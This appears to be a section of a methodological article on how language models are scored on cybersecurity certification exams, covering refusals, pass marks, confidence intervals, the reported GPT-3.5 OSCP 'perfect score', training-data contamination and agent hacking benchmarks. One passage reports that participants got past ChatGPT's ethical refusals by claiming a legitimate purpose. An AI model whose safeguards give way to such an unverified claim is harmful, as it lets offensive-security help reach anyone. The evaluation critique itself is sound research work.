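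Researchers also drop questions that don't suit a text-only test, such as those with images or drag-and-drop tasks. Witherspoon and colleagues removed one of an exam's 100 questions, which asked candidates to put four items in order. That can change the score by about a point at most. Dropping more questions leaves more uncertainty. If a researcher drops 10 of 100 questions and the model gets 72 of the other 90 right, the published score is 80%, but the score on the full exam could be anything from 72% to 82%.

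### Refusals

Chatbots sometimes refuse to answer questions about hacking. In *ChatGPT or Bard*, Raman, Calyam and Achuthan report that on some CEH questions Bard gave generic refusals, while ChatGPT referred to "ethics". A refusal earns no marks under exact-match grading, even though the model might have been able to answer correctly.

In the HR study, whether Bard ranks above ChatGPT may depend on how unanswered questions are graded. Bard gave no response to six questions, which the study appears to count among Bard's 23 wrong answers. That puts Bard at 82.8%, behind ChatGPT, which got 114 of 134 right, or 85.1% (the paper prints 84.3%). Excluding the six questions raises Bard's accuracy to 86.7%, which may put it ahead, depending on how ChatGPT did on those six.

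Counting refusals as wrong measures the help a user would get, while leaving them out comes closer to measuring the model's knowledge. Both methods are reasonable, so a study of hacking exams should report both scores and the number of refusals.

A company can also change how often its chatbot refuses requests without renaming the chatbot. *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges* (2024) reports on a hacking competition in which ChatGPT occasionally refused to help on ethical grounds, and participants got around this by explaining that they had a legitimate purpose. By January 2024, the researchers found this harder but still possible. The same questions could therefore produce a lower score a few months later, even if the chatbot had lost no knowledge.

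### Who draws the pass line

Researchers who report that a model passed because it scored above 70% or 80% have usually set that threshold themselves. The threshold may be sensible, but no certifying body has examined the model and declared it competent.

Witherspoon and colleagues bought official sample exams from the IAPP, the association that runs the privacy certifications. The IAPP reports results on a scale of up to 500, with 300 needed to pass, but doesn't disclose how it weights the questions, so the researchers estimated what share of correct answers was needed. They give 85% in one place and a range of 66% to 83% in another, then treat 83.3% as a "definite pass". Meta's Llama 3 70B answered 73 of 90 questions correctly (81.1%) on the US privacy law exam, which is well above the lower end of the range but two questions short of the definite pass.

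A pass mark also applies only to the version of the exam it was set for. A collection of questions from textbooks or websites has no official mark, because no panel has judged what a borderline candidate would score on it. Removing questions from an exam can also change the mark. Suppose experts expect a borderline candidate to answer 80 of an exam's 125 questions correctly, which makes the pass mark 64%. A researcher then drops 25 easy questions, each of which the experts gave that candidate a 90% chance of answering correctly. The candidate's expected score on the remaining 100 is $80-22.5=57.5$, so the equivalent pass mark is 57.5%. A model that scores 60% on those 100 questions should therefore pass, but it would fail if it were graded against the original 64%.

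A human baseline requires people from a defined group, such as penetration testers with five years' experience, to answer the same questions under stated conditions. A pass mark doesn't meet that requirement, although Keppler and colleagues use the typical 80% as a baseline. The testers' average could be well above the pass mark, or below it if the questions cover things that working testers normally look up. A model that scores 82% beats the pass mark, but it beats the testers only if they average less than 82%.

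### How much of a score is luck

Even with perfect marking, a score on 100 questions is only an estimate of how a model would do on the larger pool they came from. A confidence interval shows how precise the estimate is. For a model with a share $\hat p$ of $n$ questions correct, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

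where $z=1.96$ gives a 95% interval. For 75 correct answers out of 100, it runs from about 66% to 82%. On an exam with a pass mark of 70%, this score alone can't settle whether the model would pass reliably.

The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, works badly on short tests. For a model with 12 correct answers out of 14, it gives an interval from 67% to 104%, although accuracy can't exceed 100%. Wilson's formula gives 60% to 96%.

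Neither formula accounts for wrong answer keys, an unrepresentative choice of questions, or a model that has seen the questions before. Both also treat the questions as independent. If several questions share one scenario, a model that misunderstands it may get them all wrong, so the true uncertainty is larger than either formula gives.

### Comparing two chatbots

On the CEH questions, ChatGPT scored 80.8% and Bard 82.6%. Suppose that each chatbot had answered its own set of 100 independent questions. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of a gap due to chance, would be

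$$\sqrt{\frac{0.808\times0.192}{100}+\frac{0.826\times0.174}{100}}\approx 0.055,$$

or 5.5 percentage points. The actual gap of 1.8 points is about a third of that, so it is no evidence that Bard was better.

Detecting such a small difference takes a very large test. At the 3,700 questions per chatbot mentioned earlier, a real gap of 1.8 points equals two standard errors, but chance would push the measured gap below that threshold about half the time. Researchers usually want at least 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. That requires

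$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.808\times0.192+0.826\times0.174)}{0.018^2}\approx 7{,}200$$

questions for each chatbot.

Larger differences are much easier to detect. *Performance evaluation of ChatGPT, GPT-4, and Bard on the official board examination* reports results on 103 questions from a Japanese radiology exam. GPT-4 scored 65.0%, ChatGPT 40.8% and Bard 38.8%. These results were enough to show that GPT-4 was better than the other two, but not whether ChatGPT was better than Bard.

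The calculation changes if both chatbots answer the same questions, as they did in the HR study. A question that both get right, or both get wrong, says nothing about which is better. Only the questions on which exactly one of them is right matter. If these make up a share $d$ of the test and the gap between the scores is $\delta$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-\delta^2}{n}}.$$

In the HR study, ChatGPT alone was right on 15 questions and Bard alone on 12, so $d$ was 27 out of 134, or 20%. Both were wrong on eight questions, compared with an expected three to four if their mistakes had been independent. ChatGPT's lead was three questions, or 2.2 points, with a standard error of 3.9 points. Treating the results as if they came from separate sets of questions would give a standard error of 4.5 points.

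The table applies this to the CEH scores for two possible values of $d$.

| Test design | Standard error with 100 questions | Questions needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions for each chatbot | 5.5 points | 7,200 each |
| Same questions, only one chatbot right on 20% | 4.5 points | 4,800 |
| Same questions, only one chatbot right on 10% | 3.2 points | 2,400 |

Giving both chatbots the same questions makes the comparison more sensitive, but detecting a 1.8-point gap still takes thousands of questions. A real CEH exam has 125. If exactly one chatbot were right on 25 of those, the better one would have to get at least 18 of the 25, a lead of 11 questions or nearly nine points, for the difference to be statistically significant.

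## The reported perfect score on the OSCP

In May 2023, David Noever and Matt Ciolino of the company PeopleTec reported that GPT-3.5 "scored 100%" on the OSCP. The claim appears in both the abstract and the results of their paper, *Professional Certification Benchmark Dataset*. They also write that recruiters reward the certificate with large salary increases.

The OSCP is a practical exam, but every test in the paper was multiple-choice, so GPT-3.5 did not score 100% on the OSCP itself. At most, it correctly answered every question in a multiple-choice test on the subject.

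### What is in the dataset

The dataset consists of 1,149 "exams" with a total of 6,137 multiple-choice questions. About 1,100 of the exams are practice exams from ExamTopics, a website that advertises "actual exam material". They contain 5,197 questions, an average of 4.7 each, whereas a real CEH exam has 125.

The researchers call the other 49 tests "synthetically constructed". These cover exams and skills with a reputation for being hard, and they have 10 to 20 questions each, 940 in total. (A follow-up paper by Noever and Ciolino (2023), *Evaluating AI Vocational Skills Through Professional Testing*, calls the 940 "sessions", but the dataset only adds up to 6,137 if they are questions.)

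The researchers told each model that it was an expert in the relevant field and asked it to answer with a letter. They gave no example questions and set the temperature to zero where they could. They used 70% as the pass mark for every exam, regardless of the certifying body's own pass mark.

### Where the OSCP questions came from

Neither paper explains where the OSCP questions came from, how many there were or who wrote them. The researchers name a public GitHub repository for the dataset, and its question file would be the place to check. The papers themselves contain only some clues.

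The researchers say the appendix lists scores for all 1,149 exams. It ranks them by GPT-3.5's score, starting with about 145 perfect ones, but does not include the OSCP. It also omits the wine sommelier exam and the Wonderlic, a short intelligence test, which the researchers discuss among their hardest tests. Most likely, the appendix covers only the ExamTopics exams and the OSCP was one of the 49 synthetic tests, but the researchers may have left out the OSCP by mistake.

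If the OSCP test was synthetic, a language model probably wrote it. The researchers mention a separate session for answering the synthetic questions, which suggests that an earlier session produced them. They also recommend using OpenAI's API to expand the dataset beyond the 5,197 ExamTopics questions. But they never say outright that a model wrote the questions or the answer key.

This matters because a model that writes a test tends to ask about things it knows. A model asked for OSCP questions might well write one about which tool finds open ports. If it also writes the answer key, a closely related model taking the test may share its mistakes, as with model judges.

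GPT-3.5's results on the hardest tests, which include wine and beer tasting, fit this explanation. Its median score on them was apparently 100%, compared with 40% for Babbage, an older OpenAI model. A perfect score was therefore normal for GPT-3.5 on these tests, while on the ExamTopics exams it got one only about 13% of the time. If the OSCP test was among the hardest tests, GPT-3.5's 100% on it is not remarkable.

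### A perfect score on a short test

How much a perfect score means also depends on the number of questions. For a model that gets all $n$ questions right, the lower end of the Wilson interval simplifies to

$$\frac{n}{n+z^2}=\frac{n}{n+3.84}.$$

The table shows this lower end for several test lengths. The last column gives the chance of a perfect score for a model that is right 80% of the time.

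| Perfect score | Lower end of the 95% interval | Chance of a perfect score at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 57% | 33% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% | 11% |
| 20 of 20 | 84% | 1% |
| 125 of 125 | 97% | practically none |

If the OSCP test was an ordinary practice exam from ExamTopics, it probably had about five questions, and GPT-3.5's true accuracy on such questions could be as low as 57%. If it was one of the 49 synthetic tests, it probably had 20 questions. Those tests have 940 questions in total, 40 fewer than if each had 20, so at most four of them can have had as few as ten. With a perfect score on 20 questions, GPT-3.5 would probably get at least 84% of similar questions right. That estimate applies only to multiple-choice questions of the same difficulty, not to harder questions or to breaking into a machine.

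With so many short tests, perfect scores are also bound to occur. A model that gets 60% of all questions right has a $0.6^4\approx 13\%$ chance of a perfect score on a four-question exam. Over 1,100 such exams, it should get about 143 perfect scores, close to the 145 or so in the appendix. The match is partly a coincidence, since the real exams vary in length and difficulty, but it shows that a model can get that many perfect scores without mastering any of the subjects.

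The same model would pass a four-question exam even more often, scoring 70% or more nearly half the time. On a 100-question exam, it would score that high only about 2.5% of the time.

### The same model on other hacking exams

The appendix includes scores for the CEH, PenTest+ and GPEN, but not the number of questions. The scores put a lower limit on that number. For example, a score of 90% requires at least ten questions.

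| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3 | Fewest questions that fit both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEH, no version given | 67% | 67% | 3 |
| CEH version 8 | 67% | 67% | 3 |
| CEH version 10 | 80% | 90% | 10 |
| CEH version 11 | 100% | 80% | 5 |
| CEH version 12 | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| PenTest+ PT0-001 | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| PenTest+ PT0-002 | 100% | 80% | 5 |
| GPEN | 30% | 10% | 10 |

Versions 10, 11 and 12 of the CEH are successive editions of the same exam, and no single result is a safe guide to how much of the material GPT-3.5 knew. The version 11 result suggests that it had mastered the material, while the version 12 result suggests that it knew about half. If the tests had ten, five and four questions, the 95% intervals are 49% to 94%, 57% to 100% and 15% to 85%, so a model with a steady accuracy of 75% would fit all three. The average of the five CEH scores is 73%, which is crude but more believable than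 any one of them. It is also not far from the 80.8% that Raman and colleagues reported for ChatGPT.

The two PenTest+ scores are as far apart as possible. Luck could explain this if the first test was very short. A model that is right 60% of the time would get every question wrong on a two-question test 16% of the time. On a five-question test, this would happen only 1% of the time, and a fault in the test would be a more likely explanation. GPT-3 also scored zero on PT0-001, which also suggests a fault. For example, the questions may have required an image or an answer of more than one letter. The researchers suspected that unclear prompts had caused some low scores, such as those for writing and Python programming.

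GPT-3.5 failed GPEN, the one exam in the table with a fairly clear result. It answered three of ten questions correctly, which gives an interval from 11% to 60%, entirely below GIAC's current pass mark of 73%. GPEN and the OSCP both certify penetration testers, so it would be odd for a model to get a perfect score on one and 30% on the other. If the OSCP test had 20 questions, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 times, so the OSCP questions would have to be much easier for the model than the GPEN ones.

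The scores in this table appear only in the paper's appendix. A reader who skips it learns that GPT-3.5 scored 100% on the OSCP, but not that it scored 30% on GPEN.

### What the survey was for

Noever and Ciolino wanted to measure language models' vocational knowledge across many occupations, not their hacking ability. They began with a thought experiment about an employer who receives ChatGPT's résumé. Most earlier tests had used school and university exams or focused on medicine and law. A broad survey with a few questions per exam is a reasonable way to measure vocational knowledge, because luck on individual exams largely averages out over thousands of questions.

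The dataset is therefore much better for comparing models overall than for judging one model on one exam. In the appendix, GPT-3.5 scored at least 70% on about 435 exams and GPT-3 on about 235. That is strong evidence that GPT-3.5 had more knowledge, at least of the kind of material on ExamTopics. The abstract says that GPT-3 passed 39% of the exams, but that appears to be GPT-3.5's figure, since 435 is 39.5% of 1,100. GPT-3 passed about 21%.

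For the follow-up, Noever and Ciolino also tested people on 100 questions chosen at random from the dataset. A group of colleagues averaged 73.7%, and 25 crowd workers, who were paid two dollars each, averaged 43.4%. Guessing would give about 25%. Individual scores ranged from 23% to 92%. The researchers say the colleagues' average was below GPT-3's score, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-3's results in the appendix. They may again have confused the two models.

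This comparison can't show how a model ranks against professionals in their own fields. The questions ranged from cloud computing to wine, so an excellent penetration tester who knew nothing about nursing or accounting could do badly. The researchers mention domain experts among their colleagues but do not report how penetration testers did on penetration-testing questions.

In the follow-up, the researchers repeat the OSCP claim and call the result remarkable. They also warn that multiple-choice tests may favour language models and may not measure whether someone can apply knowledge in practice. A small change in wording can change a model's answer, they add, and a model may have memorised questions from its training data. To reduce the risk of memorisation, they suggest rephrasing the questions or adding negations, so that a memorised answer would no longer be correct.

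## Exam questions in the training data

Noever and Ciolino had good reason to worry that a model might have memorised their questions, since most came from ExamTopics, a public exam dump site. Keppler and colleagues used an automated program to collect questions from ExamTopics, itexams.com and free-braindumps.com, and say they did not bypass any technical protection. AI companies gather much of their training text in the same way, with crawlers that save public web pages. A crawler that visited these sites could have saved the same questions, possibly with the answers.

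Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data includes test questions or their answers. AI companies rarely disclose all of that data, so outsiders usually can't check whether it included a particular question. But they can infer that contamination is likely for a popular exam whose questions have been online for years.

Research can spread the questions further. Noever and Ciolino put their dataset in a public GitHub repository, where later crawlers could find it. Keppler and colleagues publish only summary statistics and give qualified researchers access on request, which at least keeps their corrected answer keys off the web.

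### Memorised questions, variants and ordinary knowledge

A model that correctly answers "Nmap" to the earlier question about which tool finds open ports may have memorised that exact question and its answer from a dump. It may have seen a close variant, with different wording or other wrong options. Or it may never have seen any such question and have learned what Nmap does from manuals and tutorials.

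Learning the subject from manuals is legitimate. The exam is meant to test whether a candidate knows, for example, what Nmap is for, and people also learn this by reading. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests that applies the same standard. The toolkit's web check flags a question if a search finds the question itself or a nearly identical one, but not if the pages contain only the knowledge needed to answer it.

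The effect of variants in the training data is harder to judge. A variant that asks for the same fact in other words gives the answer away almost as completely as the original. But if a model saw different addresses in the Cisco question about combining four networks into one route, it still has to do the calculation.

Memorising test questions seems to teach a model little else. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of language models on the same text, but added questions from several well-known tests to the training data of one model in each pair, with up to 256 copies of each question. On other questions from the same tests, the models trained with the added questions did no better than their counterparts, apart from small gains on two tests. So a model can get a high score on leaked questions and an ordinary score on the rest of the exam.

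People also study from dumps. A candidate who memorizes the answers and gets the same questions in the exam can earn the certificate without understanding the subject, which is one reason certifying bodies keep their questions secret. A model can be trained on dumps without anyone intending to cheat, because crawlers collect them along with everything else, but its score is no more informative than the candidate's. A test built from a dump is in one respect worse than a real exam, because it lacks the unleaked questions that may make up much of a real exam.

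### How much memorised questions can add to a score

Suppose a model has memorised a share $m$ of the questions in a test and always gets those right. If it answers a share $a$ of the others correctly, its score is

$$s=m+(1-m)a.$$

With $m=0.40$ and $a=0.68$, the score is $0.40+0.60\times0.68=0.808$, or 80.8%, which matches ChatGPT's score on the CEH questions. The value of $m$ is invented, so this is not an estimate for ChatGPT or any other model. A model with $m=0.20$ and $a=0.76$ would also score 80.8%, as would one with $m=0.60$ and $a=0.52$, so the score alone doesn't determine $m$ or $a$.

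If the memorised questions are of average difficulty, $a$ is also the score the model would have got on a clean test, and memorisation added 12.8 points in the example. But the leaked questions may be easier or harder than the rest. In general, if the model would have got a share $a_L$ of the leaked questions right anyway, memorising them adds $m(1-a_L)$ to its score.

*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the Hubble models to simulate how much this matters. Each test had 500 MMLU questions, 30% of which had leaked. The table shows how far the contaminated score typically was from the score of a model that had never seen the questions.

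| Which questions leaked | Copies in the training data | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 1 | 1.8 points |
| A random selection | 16 | 6.4 points |
| A random selection | 64 or 256 | 13.1 points |
| Easy ones | 64 or 256 | 0.5 points |
| Medium ones | 64 or 256 | 10.3 points |
| Hard ones | 64 or 256 | 29.2 points |

Leaking easy questions changed almost nothing, because the model would have answered them correctly anyway, but leaking hard ones produced an error close to the maximum of 30 points. The first three rows also show that the model does not necessarily memorise a leaked question, since a single copy made little difference.

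Exam dumps are probably closer to the hard case than to the easy one, because people tend to share difficult questions. Questions that are difficult for people may be easy for a model, though, so the effect could be smaller than the table suggests. The selection also distorts what a test built from dumps covers. Keppler and colleagues say that their sources contain too few scenario-based questions and practical configuration tasks, which are the parts of an exam closest to the work.

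### Searching for the text

The oldest way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the question. A program ignores punctuation and capitalization, splits the question into overlapping runs of, for example, 13 words, and flags the question if enough of those runs appear in the data. *MiST* (2026), a paper on language models for cybersecurity, describes a filter of this kind that removes training text if it matches any of 27,201 passages from security benchmarks, but such a filter only covers the tests the developer includes.

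Checking for 13-word matches is also easy to evade. A 20-word question contains eight runs of 13 words, and all eight include the tenth word, so changing that word leaves no match.

Outsiders who can't search the training data can search the web instead. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) did this for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. They flagged a question if the top search results contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and the correct answer. They flagged 13.8% of all questions and three of the nine on computer security. They then multiplied accuracy, the share of flagged questions and a fixed factor of 0.4 to estimate that contamination raised scores by 3 to 5.4 points, depending on the subject area. They did not measure how much any model gained.

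When a search finds an exam question in the training data, it matters whether the answer is there too, because the question alone does not reveal it. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a search engine for very large text collections, distinguishes these cases and reports that most contaminated entries contained both question and answer.

Low overlap with text on the web is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen a question. *AICrypto* (2025), a test of cryptography skills, includes 135 multiple-choice questions, and at most 12 of them overlapped by 30% or more with anything a web search found. But the researchers had rewritten questions to avoid such matches, so the result doesn't show whether a model had seen the originals.

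Questions from exam dumps are all on the web, so searching for them there is pointless. It remains unknown whether a particular model's training data included them and whether the model memorized them.

### Finishing a question from its beginning

A more direct test is to give the model the first part of a question and let it continue. If the rest is long and hard to guess, and the model reproduces it word for word, the question was almost certainly in its training data.

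In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this on mathematics problems with Alibaba's mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how often each model, given the first 60% of a problem, reproduced the remaining 40% exactly.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
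| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only the first 60% of each problem. On LiveMathBench, which came out after the model, it answered 2% correctly. This is strong evidence that the model had memorised much of MATH-500. The length of the missing part matters, because both models completed 5% of the LiveMathBench problems exactly when given 80% of each problem, presumably by guessing the last few words.

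A negative result is much weaker evidence, because a model may remember which option is right without being able to recite the question, and a chatbot may try to answer the fragment instead of continuing it. Many certification questions are also too short for the second half to show whether the model memorized them.

For multiple-choice questions, researchers can instead hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to supply it. Reddy and Karmakar tested six models this way. GPT-4o reproduced the hidden option exactly in 15.6% of cases, which is hard to explain by chance in most subjects. But their main figure, that 72.5% of questions show signs of memorisation, rests largely on weaker evidence. They counted a question if the model produced at least half the words of the hidden option or filled in a single word missing from the question. Anyone in security could complete "Which tool scans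 a network for open ___?" without having seen it before. A comparison with newly written questions would show how often models can do this without having seen the question, but Reddy and Karmakar compared their results only with random guessing.

### Token probabilities

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Text that a model has seen often tends to get high probabilities. A researcher can therefore feed in a question with its answer and compute the average log probability of its $T$ tokens,

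$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. An unusually high value suggests that the model has seen the text. A variant called Min-K% averages only the least likely tokens. Even unfamiliar text contains many predictable words, but a memorised text has few surprising ones.

Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how often such tests score a leaked question higher than a clean one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On MMLU, a refined version of Min-K% was right 56% of the time for questions with one copy in the training data, 79% for those with 16 copies, and practically always for those with 64 or more. The test is nearly useless for questions that leaked once, but those questions hardly change the model's score, as the earlier table shows.

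The greater difficulty is that the test requires the probabilities of the question's own tokens, which commercial chatbots generally don't provide. It also requires a threshold that separates memorised from unfamiliar text. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers set this threshold by adding some test questions to the training data and keeping a record of them. Ten such questions were enough in their simulation, but only the developer can use this method.

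### Rewording the question

Anyone with access to a chatbot can check for memorised answers by shuffling the options or rewording the question and seeing whether the score falls. Moving the right option from C to A will lower the score of a model that has memorised "the answer is C", but not of one that has memorised the option's text.

Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite about 100 MMLU questions in two ways. One version used different wording, and the other also described the main subject indirectly instead of naming it. The average score of the six models fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the reworded questions and 54.5% on the indirect ones, a total drop of 7 points. A second table, which averages the same results by subject, gives 66.0% for the originals and a drop of 11.5 points.

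The mistake is probably in the first table. Almost all of its percentages correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 96, but GPT-4o's 58.8% and GPT-4o-mini's 52.9% on the original questions do not. Those two scores match 10 and 9 correct answers out of 17, which is about the number of questions in a single subject. This would also explain why GPT-4o appears to score nine points higher on the reworded questions.

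Even the larger drop may not be due to memorisation, since indirect descriptions make questions harder for people too. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) found in a controlled experiment that a score can stay the same even when the training data included the test material. Singh wrote 2,048 sets of small programming tasks with four options each. The right option depended on a secret fact that the task didn't reveal, so a model without that fact could only guess. Singh trained two versions of each model, gave each version the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared the two on the same tasks.

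The versions without the fact scored about 25%, as expected. Training on the fact raised the score by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. The gain was almost the same on reworded tasks, at 3.2 to 10.3 points, and fell to 2.8 to 5.6 points on tasks with a changed structure. These gains are fairly small given that each fact appeared 64 times in the training material, but Singh chose the strength of that training, so the same gains can't be assumed for exam questions.

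In the Hubble experiments, by contrast, a model trained only on paraphrases of MMLU questions failed to answer the originals. The results may differ because each of Singh's tasks had a unique key that apparently stayed the same when the wording changed, so the model could recognise the task by its key. A model might recognise an exam question by an unusual product name in the same way, but a question about a general principle might have no such marker.

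Rewording exam questions therefore may not show whether a model has seen them before, and it may not prevent the model from recognising them. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) uses 124 questions from public websites, all paraphrased to reduce the risk of leakage. This was a sensible precaution, but a model could still have recognised some of the questions.

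### Comparing old questions with new ones

A model can't have memorised questions published after its training data ended. If it does much better on older questions than on newer ones of the same kind, contamination is a likely reason. The Qwen model's results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, are an example, although the sample is small, since 20% of 30 problems is only six.

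Certifying bodies regularly replace their exams, which seems to make the exams suitable for this method. But a new version also covers new products and attacks, which a model whose training ended earlier may not know about. It may also reuse old questions. Noever and Ciolino's scores on successive CEH versions come from too few questions to settle anything here.

For a better comparison, an expert writes a new question to match each old one in topic, format and difficulty, and the model answers both. *LastingBench* (2025) mentions a related method, PaCoST, which compares a model's confidence on the original question with its confidence on the counterpart.

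Good twins are hard to write. If a twin tests the same fact as the original question, a memorised answer may help with both and hide the contamination, but a twin that tests a different fact may be harder or easier by accident. One safeguard is to give both sets to people who have seen neither and check that they score about the same on each.

It also takes a fair number of pairs. Suppose the model scores 10 points lower on the twins and gets exactly one question right in 30% of the pairs. With the formula for two sets of results on matched questions, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires

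$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.30-0.10^2)}{0.10^2}\approx 230$$

pairs. That is nearly two full CEH exams, but it is within reach of a small research team.

### What the certification studies leave open

Neither Keppler and colleagues nor Noever and Ciolino report a test for contamination in the main text of their papers. Keppler and colleagues could have tested for it in two ways. Many of their 45 models are open-weight, so they could have computed token probabilities for those models. They also found and corrected wrong answer keys on the dump sites, so they could have checked how often a model picked the dump's wrong answer rather than one of the other wrong options. A model that did so often would almost certainly have learned the answer from a dump, and memorisation would have lowered its score on those questions.

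Their results contain some evidence against widespread memorisation. The Fortinet NSE questions came from the same kind of public site as the others, yet the best score was 62.4%, or 88 of 141. The two models with this score therefore either had not memorised the right answers to the 53 questions they each missed or did not recall them in the test. They may still have memorised many of the 88 answers they got right.

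The Hubble experiments suggest why a model might not remember a public question. With the same number of copies of a text, a model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than one trained on 100 billion, because the copies made up a smaller share of its training data. When the copies appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest Hubble run, which should dilute a rare question even more. But larger models need fewer copies to memorise something, so the results don't translate directly to commercial models. A crawl may also have saved a question without its answer, for example if the site shows the answer only after a click.

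Memorisation and ordinary knowledge could each explain why models score much higher on Cisco's exams, up to 91.5%, than on Fortinet's. Cisco's exams are more popular, so there are probably more copies of their questions, but there are also more textbooks and tutorials about Cisco networks. Twin questions for both exams could separate the two explanations.

### Walkthroughs of practice machines

Solutions to practical tests can also end up in the training data. Training platforms such as Hack The Box eventually retire their practice machines, and players then publish step-by-step walkthroughs of how to break in. A model that has read one may know which service is vulnerable and which exploit works before it runs any commands. As with exam questions, a model that succeeds may instead have read about a similar machine or learned the technique, as human students do.

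Knowing a walkthrough helps less than knowing the answer to a multiple-choice question, because someone still has to carry out the attack. In the earlier example of a break-in with five steps and an 80% chance at each, the chance of success was 33%. If a walkthrough makes two of the steps certain, the chance rises to $0.8^3$, or 51%. The gain would be larger on machines where the hard part is finding the weakness than on those where it is getting the exploit to work.

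The closest evidence comes from the practical part of *AICrypto*, which has 150 capture-the-flag challenges in cryptography. Official solutions to 85 of them were online. The models did no better on these than on the other 65, and tended to do worse. *AICrypto* concludes that contamination did not meaningfully inflate the results.

That is some reassurance, but the comparison is fairly weak. The organisers may be more likely to publish solutions to hard challenges, which would hide a benefit from having read them. Players may have published their own solutions to the other 65, and some official solutions may have appeared after the models' training ended. For a model that solves about half the challenges, the gap between groups of this size would also need to be around 16 points to stand out from chance. And a walkthrough might save more work in breaking into a machine than in breaking a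 cipher.

An agent with internet access can search for the machine's name during the test and follow the walkthrough, even if the walkthrough wasn't in its training data. Similarly, a chatbot with a search tool can look up an exam question and copy the answer.

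## Agents on practice machines and simulated networks

An agent that has found a walkthrough still has to carry out the attack, which is what practical exams test. There is no known account of an agent sitting the OSCP+, the CPTS or the CEH Practical, either under supervision or on a replica of the exam. One may exist, because an attempt by a hobbyist or a company could easily go unnoticed. OffSec forbids agents in the OSCP+, and Hack The Box requires a written agreement before anyone tests a model on its content, so people who tried without permission would have little reason to publish.

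The evidence on whether agents can do what these exams demand comes from substitutes, ranging from practice exams for a different certificate to a simulated company network that a British government institute built to be hard to break into.

### Two practice exams in web hacking

The Burp Suite Certified Practitioner (BSCP) is a practical certification in attacking websites. Burp Suite is a program for inspecting and changing the traffic between a browser and a website. The blogger azisaz describes giving two BSCP practice exams to Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model. The scaffold let the model control a browser, read the traffic in Burp Suite and send altered requests. Each exam required three attacks in sequence: stealing a user's session, gaining higher privileges through the database, and running commands on the server. The model finished one exam in about 40 minutes and the other in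 about 25.

This is much closer to the OSCP+ than any multiple-choice question is, because each attack depends on the one before. But azisaz set up the environment and occasionally nudged the model in the right direction, and without a list of the nudges, it is unclear how much help the model had. A hint to drop one idea and try another can save hours. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote most of the article about its own performance.

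The practice exams cover only websites, so even an agent that succeeded on them without help would not have been tested on the Windows network, which is worth 40 of the 100 points in the OSCP+.

### Earlier systems

The first systems left more of the work to people. In PentestGPT, from 2023, the model suggested the next step and a person carried it out, much as in Tann and colleagues' capture-the-flag tests. Happe and Cito connected models directly to a command line, first to study privilege escalation on single Linux machines and later to study attacks on a simulated Active Directory network.

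By 2024, an open benchmark offered 33 vulnerable systems, some artificial and others closer to real ones. Researchers used it to compare a fully autonomous agent with one that a person could assist, and its milestones showed how far a failed attempt had got. Scores from this period are a poor guide to current models, but later tests still differ in their use of human help and credit for partial progress.

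### Hack The Box's benchmark

Hack The Box, which runs the CPTS, has also tested agents on its own exercises. Its *Benchmarking LLMs for cybersecurity* (2026) covers ten models and ten web challenges spanning the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of the most serious risks to web applications. Each model attempted each challenge ten times, for a total of 1,000 runs. All models had the same instructions and the same three tools: a planner for tracking tasks, a command line, and a tool that checked whether a flag was correct. The agents worked without human help, and an attempt counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right flag within 100 turns.

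Most models solved the very easy and easy challenges nearly every time. All the models did much worse on the medium challenges, although Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did somewhat better than the rest. Gemini 3 Pro solved two hard challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved one but only once, and the other eight models solved none. Agents that failed often ran out of turns or kept repeating the same steps without making progress.

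The turn limit probably explains some of the failures. An agent that ran one command a minute would reach 100 turns in an hour and 40 minutes, while an OSCP+ candidate has almost a day. But the agents had an advantage over candidates in that the flag checker showed immediately whether they had succeeded, while the OSCP+ control panel doesn't confirm that an entry is correct.

The results for each difficulty level also rest on very few challenges, since ten challenges over four levels average two or three per level. Repeating a challenge ten times shows how reliably a model solves that challenge, but not whether it could solve a different one. A model that fails all ten attempts might still succeed one time in four, because the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate extends to about 28%. When a model succeeds, it may have read a solution during training. The security company NCC Group gives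 this warning about its own tests with Hack The Box challenges.

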